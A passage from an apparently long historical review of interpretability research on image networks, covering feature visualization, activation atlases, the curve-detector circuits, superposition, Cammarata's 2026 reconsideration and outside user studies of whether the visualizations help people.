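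Each picture took 2,560 steps with Adam, a common variant of the gradient method. The researchers thought the results looked much better and developed faster, but acknowledged that a fair comparison was difficult because each method has its own settings. They also couldn't tell whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or led it to different images. Their evidence was a side-by-side comparison of the pictures, which they did not score.

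Mordvintsev had already found that balancing the frequencies in the gradient had a dramatic effect. Olah realized that this was equivalent to taking ordinary gradient steps in different coordinates, and the two then tried several versions. According to the article's credits, this work was probably the article's biggest technical contribution. It is a good example of Olah and Carter's argument in *Research Debt*, because a clearer explanation of an existing trick led to a better method.

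Others are still working on the problem. Papernotes' *VITAL* summarizes a 2025 conference paper whose method matches the network's activations to those that real photographs produce, instead of making one activation as large as possible.

### One neuron, several pictures

A single picture can mislead even when it is free of noise, because it shows only one thing that activates the neuron strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore generated several images at once, using a diversity term that favored differences between them. Mordvintsev had the idea for this term, and Olah refined it.

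To compare two images, they used a method from artistic style transfer, in which a program repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. For each image they calculated a table called a Gram matrix:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel *i*) × (activation of channel *j*),

where the sum runs over all positions in the image. An entry is large when two detectors respond strongly in the same places. The table ignores where those places are, so the computer gains little by moving the same pattern to another corner. The diversity term is then the negative of the similarity between the tables, added up over all pairs of images. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two tables when each is written out as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when the entries are in the same proportions and 0 when the tables have nothing in common.

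The article's best demonstration concerns a neuron in the layer "mixed4a" that seems to detect fur. The ordinary picture shows two eyes and downward curves, which could suggest that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. The pictures made with the diversity term have fur in common, but some have no eyes and one has upward curves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert checked the fur explanation against photographs and found it broadly correct. One photograph that activated the neuron showed a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur.

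This comes close to a proper test, since the pictures led to a prediction that the photographs could have contradicted. But the researchers chose the neuron and checked the prediction by eye. The diversity term can also create meaningless differences, such as stray eyes, because it rewards any difference.

Other neurons were harder to describe. One responded to several types of ball, which is still a single idea, but another, in the layer "mixed4e", responded to cats, foxes and cars. Later Distill articles call neurons like this, which appear to respond to several unrelated things, polysemantic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that single neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

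A combination of neurons might be a better unit than a single neuron. In a layer with 500 channels, the activations at one position are 500 numbers, which together give a point in a 500-dimensional space. Any combination of neurons is a direction in that space. Adding a neuron for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" gave a picture of a black and white mosaic. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether single neurons are any more meaningful than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed meaningful, but less often than neurons. They printed no counts, and they said in a caption that they had picked the examples of random directions by hand. They admitted that they had "almost no clue" how to find the meaningful directions.

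The article has interactive diagrams and an appendix with a picture for every channel in InceptionV1. The appendix helps protect against cherry-picking, because readers can look at the channels the main text leaves out.

### Connecting the pictures to a decision

A picture of a floppy ear shows what a neuron detects, but not whether the network uses that neuron to recognize a dog. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network contributed to the output.

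One of their examples is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. Even an expert isn't helped by an ordinary printout of a layer's activations, which Olah and Satyanarayan describe as something like "neuron 538 fired a little bit". With their colleagues, they replaced each neuron's number with a picture of what it detects and sorted the pictures by how strongly the neurons fired. They called this a "semantic dictionary". For one patch of the photograph, a reader might see a floppy ear, a dog's snout and some fur.

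They preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy ear detectors that respond to ears of slightly different length and droop. Repeating the process for every patch and several layers shows edges in the early layers, and ears, snouts and legs in later ones.

Attribution estimates how much each detector contributes to the network's answer. The researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by the rate at which the output score rises with that activation. If a floppy ear detector has an activation of 3, and each additional unit would raise the "Labrador retriever" score by 0.4, the detector is credited with 1.2. The interface compares the evidence for "Labrador retriever" with the evidence for "tiger cat", and the floppy ears count toward the Labrador. Readers can hover over a detector to see a heatmap of where it responds in the photograph,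 or click on it to see which detectors in earlier layers fed into it and which later ones it supports.

This calculation assumes that a neuron's effect on the output is linear, which is often false. If the output is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, it equals 6, but the rule credits each neuron with 6, for a total of 12. Raising the activations from zero one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the first increase changes nothing and whichever neuron is raised second gets all the credit. Researchers call this dependence on order "path dependence".

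Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues discussed the problem openly. They argued that attribution is well founded between neighboring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear, and this follows from how the network works. They also said that in their experience attribution was fairly consistent between more distant layers if both represented high-level features, but they gave no measurements to support this.

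A single layer has tens of thousands of neurons, which is too many pictures for anyone to look at. They therefore sorted the neurons into a few groups by non-negative matrix factorization. They wrote the activations as a table *A*, with one row for each position in the photograph and one column for each channel, and looked for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

*A* ≈ *WH*.

*H* lists which channels belong to each group and how strongly, and *W* lists how strongly each group is present at each position. For example, the detectors for floppy ears and fur might have activations of 4 and 2 at one position, and 2 and 1 at another. A single group with weights 2 and 1 reproduces all four numbers if its strength is 2 at the first position and 1 at the second. For a layer of realistic size, with 200 positions and 500 channels, the full table has 100,000 entries, while six groups need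 only 6 × (200 + 500) = 4,200 numbers.

"Non-negative" means that no entry in the smaller tables may fall below zero, so the groups cannot cancel each other out. This makes the copy of *A* slightly less accurate, but Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought it made the groups easier to understand. In the photograph of the puppy and kitten, a group might cover most of an ear or a face, and readers could follow a handful of such groups from layer to layer. The computer has to find new groups for each photograph.

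The article does not test whether the explanation is true. An obvious test would have been to switch off the floppy ear detectors and check whether the Labrador score fell by about as much as the attribution predicted. The article also does not test whether users predict the network's mistakes better with the interface than without it. It calls its interfaces "speculative", devotes a section to whether people should trust them, and says that a trustworthy interface must not mislead its users. This standard is sensible, but nobody had yet checked whether these interfaces met it.

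### A map of a million activations

The interfaces in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explain one photograph at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of everything a layer responds to. Carter, Distill's other founding editor, wrote most of the article and ran most of the experiments, according to the credits.

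"Activation Atlas" (2019) ran a million training photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one randomly chosen position in each, giving a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers. A program called UMAP then placed each list as a point on a flat map, keeping lists with similar numbers close together. The paper divided the map into a grid and averaged the lists in each square. If a square contained only the lists (4, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 4), for example, its average would be (3, 0, 3). The paper then used feature visualization to generate a picture for each average.

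They changed the objective slightly for this last step. The usual objective for a combination of neurons is the dot product *h* · *v*, where *v* is the target list and *h* is the list the new image produces. An image can score well just by activating a few neurons very strongly, so they multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between *h* and *v*. A high score then also required the proportions in *h* to be close to those in *v*.

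The finished map of a middle layer has animal heads in one corner and fur, legs and feet further down. Bare ground is below the feet, followed by beaches and then open water. Readers can zoom in, switch between layers, and highlight the squares that contribute most to a chosen category. For "fireboat" in a middle layer, these squares show windows, cranes and water. The windows count even more strongly toward "streetcar", so the water helps to tell the two apart. The map of an earlier layer shows mostly textures, and the pictures in the last layer are close to the final categories. For example, sand and water are separate in a middle layer but merge into something like a sandbar later.

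Carter, Armstrong and colleagues then used the maps to find ways to fool the network. They took two similar categories, such as "grey whale" and "great white shark", and arranged the pictures from left to right by how much more they counted toward one than the other. One picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for baseballs and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale should make the network label the photograph as a shark.

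Adding a small baseball to the picture changed the network's top answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". A comparison of snorkelers with scuba divers showed a similar overlap, since the network apparently recognized air tanks with its detector for steam locomotives. Noodles counted toward "wok" and against "frying pan", probably because more of the training photographs of woks had noodles in them.

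The researchers tested ten patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended category in about two out of five photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that the noodle patch worked 45 percent of the time and some other patches up to 93 percent. The researchers also tried patches of random noise, to make sure the real ones weren't working merely by covering part of the original object.

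This is the strongest evidence in the three articles, because a person read something off a picture, predicted how the network would fail, and then counted how often it did. The baseball is more convincing than the noodles, because anyone might guess that noodles go with woks, but few people would think of using a baseball to make the network label a whale as a shark. A further comparison with patches people chose without seeing the map would have shown how much the map helped.

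Carter, Armstrong and colleagues stated most of the limits of these success rates themselves. They tested only one network, on photographs from its own training set, and said that not every pair of categories reveals such a patch. Choosing the best of four corners for each photograph also raises the success rate. Patches that other researchers had designed by computer worked far more reliably, but the baseball also suggests why the network is fooled.

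The map is less reliable than the patches. UMAP reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and different settings can give a different layout. Averaging can hide important features if the squares are too large. The researchers also tried clustering, which groups the activations directly and avoids some of these problems, but rejected it because its pictures were "subjectively worse and less interpretable".

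It is reasonable for researchers to keep the method whose pictures make the most sense to them, but those pictures are then only weak evidence that the network organizes its activations in a sensible way. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the atlases "seem to strongly suggest" that activations can be meaningful to people. The choice of network raises the same problem. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so they may have got better results than they would have on a typical network.

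### Open code and few measurements

In March 2018, alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the group released Lucid, the software it used to make its pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had written most of it. Readers could use the notebooks for all three articles to replace the photograph or choose another neuron, and researchers could import their own networks.

Lucid had 4,683 stars (bookmarks) and 656 forks (copies that people can modify) by January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. These figures show interest in the code and some intention to build on it, but they don't measure how much research came out of it.

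The code for *Lucid* has become harder to run. Its documentation describes it as research code that volunteers maintain, with no guarantee that it will work. It depended on the first version of TensorFlow, and Google's free notebook service later stopped supporting the setting that the notebooks used to select that version. Someone has since adapted a copy of *Lucid* to the second version. The original project was last changed in February 2023, and its owners have archived it.

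The articles were rigorous in that anyone could reproduce their experiments as long as the notebooks worked. The researchers published their exact settings and listed many of their own doubts. But reproducing a picture doesn't confirm that it was interpreted correctly. Anyone who ran the ordinary optimization on the fur neuron would get the same dog's head and could draw the same wrong conclusion.

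Distill instructed its reviewers, in a worksheet, to count better explanations, conceptual progress and new interfaces as research contributions, along with new results. By that standard, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* was a contribution even if nobody had measured how well its interfaces worked.

Olah has defended this style of research. He thinks scientists, at least in machine learning, rely too much on summary statistics because they are easy to plot, and miss things they would notice if they could explore the data interactively. The baseball example supports him, since Carter, Armstrong and colleagues found it by browsing a map and would hardly have thought to test it otherwise. Once they had the idea, it was easy to test, and many ideas in the other two articles would have been just as easy.

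None of the articles tested whether the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do better than ordinary photographs would. Outside researchers later ran that experiment with human participants, and Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues then questioned whether feature visualizations are reliable. Olah had also become more cautious. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (80,000 Hours, 2021), he said that neural networks are "very easy to misunderstand". By then he was studying circuits, pieces of a network small enough for him to check an explanation against the weights.

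## The articles' own experiments, 2020 to 2021: tracing how neurons are wired together

Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. At OpenAI, Gabriel Goh and then Nick Cammarata took up the work, and Cammarata traced much larger circuits and studied the curve detectors in detail. In March 2020 the team introduced its approach in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that Olah mostly wrote. In it, they asked what researchers would find by spending thousands of hours following a network's individual neurons and connections.

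### Three claims about neural networks

The essay's form is modeled on the work of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two are still accepted in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong, and they called all three of their own speculative.

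They claimed that features are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. A feature in their sense can be a combination of neurons, though a single neuron is often enough. After thousands of hours of looking at neurons, they were fairly confident that the typical neuron makes sense, or that some combination of neurons does where a single one doesn't. They acknowledged that some researchers took it for granted that neurons are meaningful, while others suspected that networks mostly detect textures and that it was a mistake to think neurons detect ears or wheels.

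They also claimed that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can study circuits as rigorously as features. Here they sounded confident but also surprised, because they had expected a mess and found orderly, often symmetrical structures. All their examples came from InceptionV1.

They were least sure of the claim they called universality, that similar features and circuits recur across different networks. Their evidence was only "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and one other early feature in four well-known image classifiers, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They suspected the claim was true, but didn't know whether these simple features were typical. Circuit research would still be possible without universality, but much less appealing, because researchers would have to study a few important networks one at a time and could no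 longer hope to compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020) immediately praised the essay for making specific, testable claims that people might build a field on. *Zoom In* thanks him among the team's colleagues and friends, so he wasn't a detached reader.

### How a neuron can prefer one angle

Reading the weights involves working out what a filter responds to. For example, a filter might cover three by three pixels and have the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row. If the right-hand column of the image patch is bright (1) and the rest is dark (0), each row contributes 1 and the activation is 3.

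If the edge is turned by 45 degrees, the rows of the patch become (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The rows contribute 1, 1 and 0, so the activation falls to 2. After another 45 degrees, only the bottom row is bright. Its left and right ends cancel, so the activation is 0. The filter responds to vertical edges, and its response weakens as they tilt. Turning the weights by 90 degrees gives a detector for horizontal edges, with activations of 0, 2 and 3 for the same three patches.

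A neuron in the next layer can combine these two filters into a crude curve detector. It adds the vertical filter's activation at the upper right to the horizontal filter's activation at the lower left, and subtracts 4. The lower right quarter of a dark disc has a vertical edge at the upper right and a horizontal edge at the lower left, so the result is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. A straight diagonal edge through both places gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. A straight vertical edge through only the upper right gives 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, which the neuron turns into 0.

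Anyone who saw these weights could work out, without looking at any pictures, that the neuron responds to a curve. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them, as in this example. Olah and colleagues read the circuits of real neurons in the same way.

### Seven checks on the curve detectors

The articles' main case was a family of neurons in "mixed3b", an early layer of InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. *Zoom In* outlined seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then devoted *Curve Detectors* to these neurons, testing their responses to curves of different orientations and radii.

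Feature visualization reliably produced curves. Olah and colleagues valued the method for showing cause and effect, since everything in the finished image is there because it raised the neuron's activation.

Tests with photographs gave the same result. The photographs that activated a neuron most strongly had curves in the expected orientation, and those that activated it moderately had rougher curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. The moderate cases are useful because a neuron may also respond more weakly to something else, which may not appear in the photographs that activate it most.

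But photographs of curves also contain other things, so the researchers also drew curves, varying the orientation, the tightness of the bend and the background. The neurons responded only to curves near their preferred orientation, and didn't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.

They then took photographs that activated one neuron and rotated them. That neuron's activation gradually fell while the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose, much as the responses of one filter above fall from 3 to 2 to 0 while the other's rise from 0 to 2 to 3. If one neuron had been responding to, say, the rim of a cup and its neighbor to a dog's back, there would be no reason to expect this shift when the same photograph was rotated. In 2019, Brian Wandell had pressed the team about studying neurons as families and about tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a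 property such as angle. Olah and colleagues said his criticism had made their work much stronger.

The remaining arguments are based on the weights. The curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each simpler curve detector connects to a full one through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two respond to similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace out a curve, so the full detector responds when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. Simpler curve detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the full detector.

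This reading leaves many smaller weights unexplained, although nothing in them suggested a second cause of firing. InceptionV1 also computes the connection in two steps and sets negative totals to zero between them. The researchers ignored this zeroing when they multiplied the two steps together to get a single grid.

They also looked at how later layers use the curve detectors. The neurons that use them most detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the weights combine the curves as one would expect for those shapes. This suggests that the curve detectors do respond to curves, because neurons that really responded to fur, or to some texture that happens to appear along curved edges, would not help much in detecting circles.

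Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned from the weights to build a small network to replace the neurons, setting its weights by hand instead of training it. They then showed the same drawn curves to the handmade neurons and the originals, and reported that the handmade neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. *Zoom In* had similarly reported that the handmade weights "significantly mimic" the real detectors.

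The copy is therefore close but not exact. It shows that the algorithm the team inferred from the weights is enough to detect curves roughly as InceptionV1 does. It can't show that the real neurons respond only to curves, because a comparison on drawn curves would miss an occasional response to something else. Olah and colleagues conceded that the curve detectors in general might have such rare secondary responses.

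### Why several checks are better than one picture

Using several checks helps answer the objection that people see curves in these images for the same reason they see faces in clouds, because each check has a different weakness. A generated image can contain artifacts, a photograph mixes the curve with its surroundings, and a drawing may be too simple to show what happens in a real scene. If a wrong explanation had a one in three chance of passing any given check, and the checks were fully independent, it would pass four of them about once in 81 tries.

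The checks aren't fully independent. The same few people ran them on the same network, and anyone who misunderstood the simpler detectors that feed a curve detector would also misinterpret its weights. But the later checks rely less on personal judgment, because a neuron's response to a line at a known angle can be measured, and a handmade copy built on a wrong theory would probably not respond like the original.

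The curve detectors were also an easy case. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the series, points out that scientists had already found such cells in the visual cortex of animals. This makes the explanation more believable, but it also means the team knew what to look for. The article itself is about neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. The researchers hadn't expected these neurons and were confused by them at first, so they were less likely to be seeing what they had hoped to see. According to Olah and colleagues, all seven checks worked here too, with some adjustment.

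Olah and colleagues thought circuits could also improve the field's reputation. They wrote that interpretability researchers worried about not being taken seriously because their work seemed too qualitative. Researchers also disagreed about how to judge the work. Those from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, while those from human-computer interaction preferred user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed the standard of the natural sciences, that evidence must be able to disprove a claim. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how editing its weights will change the network's behavior.

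This answered critics better than *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had, but it covered a much narrower subject. Many of the circuits had fewer than a dozen features, and a correct account of one circuit explains very little about why the whole network labels a photograph as it does.

The team did describe one larger circuit, which recognizes dogs' heads over four layers. The network detects heads facing left and heads facing right along two mirrored paths, each of which inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The researchers were surprised that training had found this design rather than a cruder one that detects eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They left testing this circuit by editing its weights to a future article, though.

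### The car that seemed to hide among the dogs

Olah and colleagues saw polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as a major threat to their program. Their example was a neuron from *Feature Visualization* that responds to both cats and cars. They firmly rejected the idea that it was detecting something cats and cars have in common, because the generated images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

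Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and researchers can't tell from the weight alone which ones matter.

The team thought it had found out why such neurons form. A neuron in the layer "mixed4c" detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and its weights are as easy to follow as those of the curve detectors. In the next layer, it connects to a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, where one would expect another car detector.

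Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They thought the network saves neurons by spreading a feature over several that already have other uses. Suppose a layer has three neurons, each for a different breed of dog, and none to spare for cars. A car could then activate all three at once, giving (1, 1, 1), while a dog activates only the neuron for its breed, giving (1, 0, 0), for example. A neuron in the next layer can recover the car by adding the three activations and subtracting 2. The result is 1 for a car and −1 for any one dog, and the −1 becomes 0. Another neuron can recover the first breed by subtracting the second and third activations from the first. The other two breeds can be recovered the same way, so the three neurons represent four features.

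The trick fails if a car and a dog appear together. The activations for a car and the first breed are (2, 1, 1), and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the network misses the dog. The trick therefore works only for things that rarely appear in the same photograph. It can represent many more things in a large layer, because an *n*-dimensional space has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

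The car circuit mattered to the argument because the network already had a neuron for cars alone, and then seemed to mix cars with dogs in later neurons. If cars and dogs had been mixed from the start, the network might simply have failed to separate them.

Superposition changed how people studied networks, because if features are spread across neurons, researchers have to recover them before they can read any circuits. They now often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Gorton (2024) went back to the early layers of InceptionV1 with this method, using lists two to eight times as long as the number of channels and paying particular attention to the curve detectors. At least some neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret turned out to help represent features they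 could understand.

This is a good sign of standing, since Gorton worked at another company, Cellware Labs, and built directly on the curve articles. It also gives some support to the idea that single neurons can be the wrong thing to study. However, Gorton's experiments stopped at the layer with the curve detectors, well before the car circuit.

### Cammarata withdraws the example

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay published by Goodfire, that he and Olah had misread the circuit they found in 2019. He no longer believes that the car was hiding. He calls the whole essay an informal working hypothesis, but he is definite on this point.

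His argument depends on what happens in the later layers. In the example with three dog neurons, superposition works only because a later neuron adds up all three activations and recovers the car feature. Cammarata says that no later neuron in InceptionV1 does this, and that the car feature was just one of the ordinary features from which the next neurons were built. He adds that this was the only circuit of its kind the team showed and the only one he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another.

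He also disagrees with *Zoom In* about the neuron for cats and cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In 2020 he and his co-authors explicitly denied that cats and cars shared any such feature. The methods from the curve articles are well suited to testing his new view. If the neuron detects a V, a plain drawing of one should activate it, and the response should fade as the drawing rotates.

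The account of the curve detectors holds up much better than the account of the car circuit. Seven kinds of evidence supported it, and Cammarata's new position, that neurons are mostly legible, if anything supports it further. The account of the car relied on one circuit, and the team didn't check it with anything like the handmade copy. Yet Cammarata says that such examples convinced much of the field, himself included. Researchers respected the group's work enough that a single striking case could influence them strongly.

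Cammarata then asks why almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He blames flaws in the 2014 design, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made the result look even worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary design improvements that engineers have adopted since 2014. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret.

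He trained further versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable too. Neurons in the smaller networks were less specific, whereas under the superposition hypothesis each should have had to represent more unrelated things. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has several for particular kinds of car.

These results are strong evidence that a network of this size doesn't have to be hard to interpret. They are weaker evidence about the original network, because the improved one is a different network, so Cammarata also retrained the old design and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. He reports that they came to respond to related subjects rather than arbitrary ones. The percentages depend on what he counts as easy to interpret, a kind of judgment he says he got wrong in 2019.

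He calls the growth he saw "recursive generalization". In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responds to unrelated things, because they wouldn't have seen each response grow out of the last.

The most ambitious part of the essay concerns language models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a very small model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, he now estimates that about 90 percent of its neurons have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He counts each neuron's positive and negative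 activations separately.

Cammarata warns against taking the numbers too literally, since they depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. A neuron that detects references to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. One tool listed further "unrelated" jobs for this neuron because the tool analyzed only the words before each activation, when the neuron was often signaling that the next word would be "boat".

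### The replies

The essay appeared on October 15, and within days people were arguing about it publicly. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. The same summary reports that established researchers were much less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay offered little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall picture. He also thought Cammarata was stretching the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

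Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whom *Zoom In* thanks for his support, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models. His figure and Cammarata's estimate can both be true, because labeling each neuron does not explain how billions of weights produce an answer. Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

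More detailed replies came in November, mainly about language models. They test whether superposition is a good general explanation, but they can't settle what the car circuit was doing in InceptionV1.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, defends part of it. A language model passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and the neurons in each layer read from this list and add their results to it. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the list, where the need to save space is greatest, but not in the neurons. If features overlapped everywhere, they would interfere with one another too much, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the 2020 team was right that networks store more features than they can keep separate. Linsefors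 also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came closer to supporting Cammarata. They did the work through a fellowship program at Anthropic. They studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron helps produce the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

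They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so Shone and Dunlap consider such facts readable even when spread across many neurons. Understanding how a model recalls a fact still requires looking at a whole group of neurons.

On November 10 Goodfire followed with its own technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. It found that neurons in language models are sparse, meaning that few matter at any moment, and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. One model in the study selects parts of each layer for a given word, and those parts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. When the researchers kept only the 320 most active and set the others to zero, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent.

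The pseudonymous critic inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that that figure came from a single model. The critic tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each has to keep to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many for each word.

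This is consistent with the estimate that 90 percent of neurons have one main job, but it limits how useful that estimate is, because the work of explaining an answer depends on the number of neurons a person has to read, not the share. The models people most want to understand are also much larger than any of these 23. The blogger testingthewaters, who admired the Goodfire work, noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the methods apply to those companies' unpublished designs, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

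## Controlled tests by outside researchers: whether the pictures can be trusted

Cammarata withdrew his reading of the car circuit more than six years after he helped publish it, but outside researchers began checking the group's work much sooner. From 2020 they ran experiments to test whether the pictures produced by feature visualization, the method behind most of Distill's interpretability articles, help people predict what a neuron will do.

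### The general objection

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), two researchers at Facebook, argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that such experiments were needed because the field relied too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could disprove. They thought pictures made this worse, because a vivid image gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate.

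One of their examples, which they credit to Huszár, is a neuron that responds to static, like the noise on an untuned television. Each pixel of static varies around a middle gray, so the most probable image is a plain gray square, even though real static almost never looks like one. A program that searches for the image that most activates the neuron may therefore produce a gray square, and anyone who sees it will think the neuron detects blank surfaces.

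Something similar had already happened with saliency maps, a form of attribution meant to show which pixels mattered most to a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos recount that in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues gave networks random weights and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps tended to highlight edges, which people also find important, so the maps looked right even when the network had learned nothing.

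Leavitt and Morcos also showed how to turn a vague claim into a testable one. Nobody can disprove that neurons with a clear preference are "the foundation" of a network, because "foundation" could mean almost anything. The claim that some of these neurons exist isn't much better, since a few might exist by chance. A more useful prediction is that switching them off will make the network less accurate. In the strongest version of this prediction, switching off neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and more selective neurons should have a larger effect. If the network represents curves by combinations of neurons instead, removing the right combination should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

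They doubted that single neurons were the right thing to study. In earlier work, they had trained networks with a penalty that discouraged neurons from responding much more to some categories than to others. Accuracy barely suffered and sometimes improved, so a network apparently doesn't need a "dog neuron" to recognize dogs. This matters less for the curve detectors, which would score low on this kind of selectivity anyway because objects in most categories have curves.

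The criticism fits *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* better than it fits the *Circuits* articles. *Zoom In* had made much the same demand seven months earlier, and the curve detectors had passed several such tests. Leavitt and Morcos didn't want to abolish pictures, and they called intuition essential as long as researchers treat it as a source of hypotheses and "question their 'wow'".

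### Choosing between two photographs

In the same month, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen published a direct test of the pictures, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They used InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and made their pictures with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

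In the main version of the test, a participant sees nine images that activate one channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs appear between them, and the participant picks the one that activates the channel more. If all nine strong images contain fur, for example, and only one of the new photographs shows a furry animal, the choice is easy. Someone who guesses will be right 50 percent of the time.

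Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time with generated pictures and were close to chance with no explanatory images, so the pictures helped. But Borowski and colleagues had also included ordinary photographs that activate the channel, intending them only as a baseline, and people chose correctly 92 percent of the time with these. With the generated pictures, they made more than twice as many mistakes, were less confident, and took about 3.7 seconds longer on the questions they got right.

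A second experiment with 23 people compared experts, who knew about feature visualization or at least convolutional networks, with people who didn't. The researchers had expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference. Both groups did better with photographs than with generated pictures. The gap was smaller when participants saw only one strongly activating image. They then answered correctly 73 percent of the time with a photograph and about 65 percent with a generated picture.

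Borowski and colleagues also tested the common suspicion that researchers publish only their best pictures. They compared channels that looked especially easy to interpret with channels chosen at random. People did slightly better on the selected channels, but the difference wasn't significant. This result favors Olah and his colleagues, since it suggests the examples in their articles weren't much more informative than the rest.

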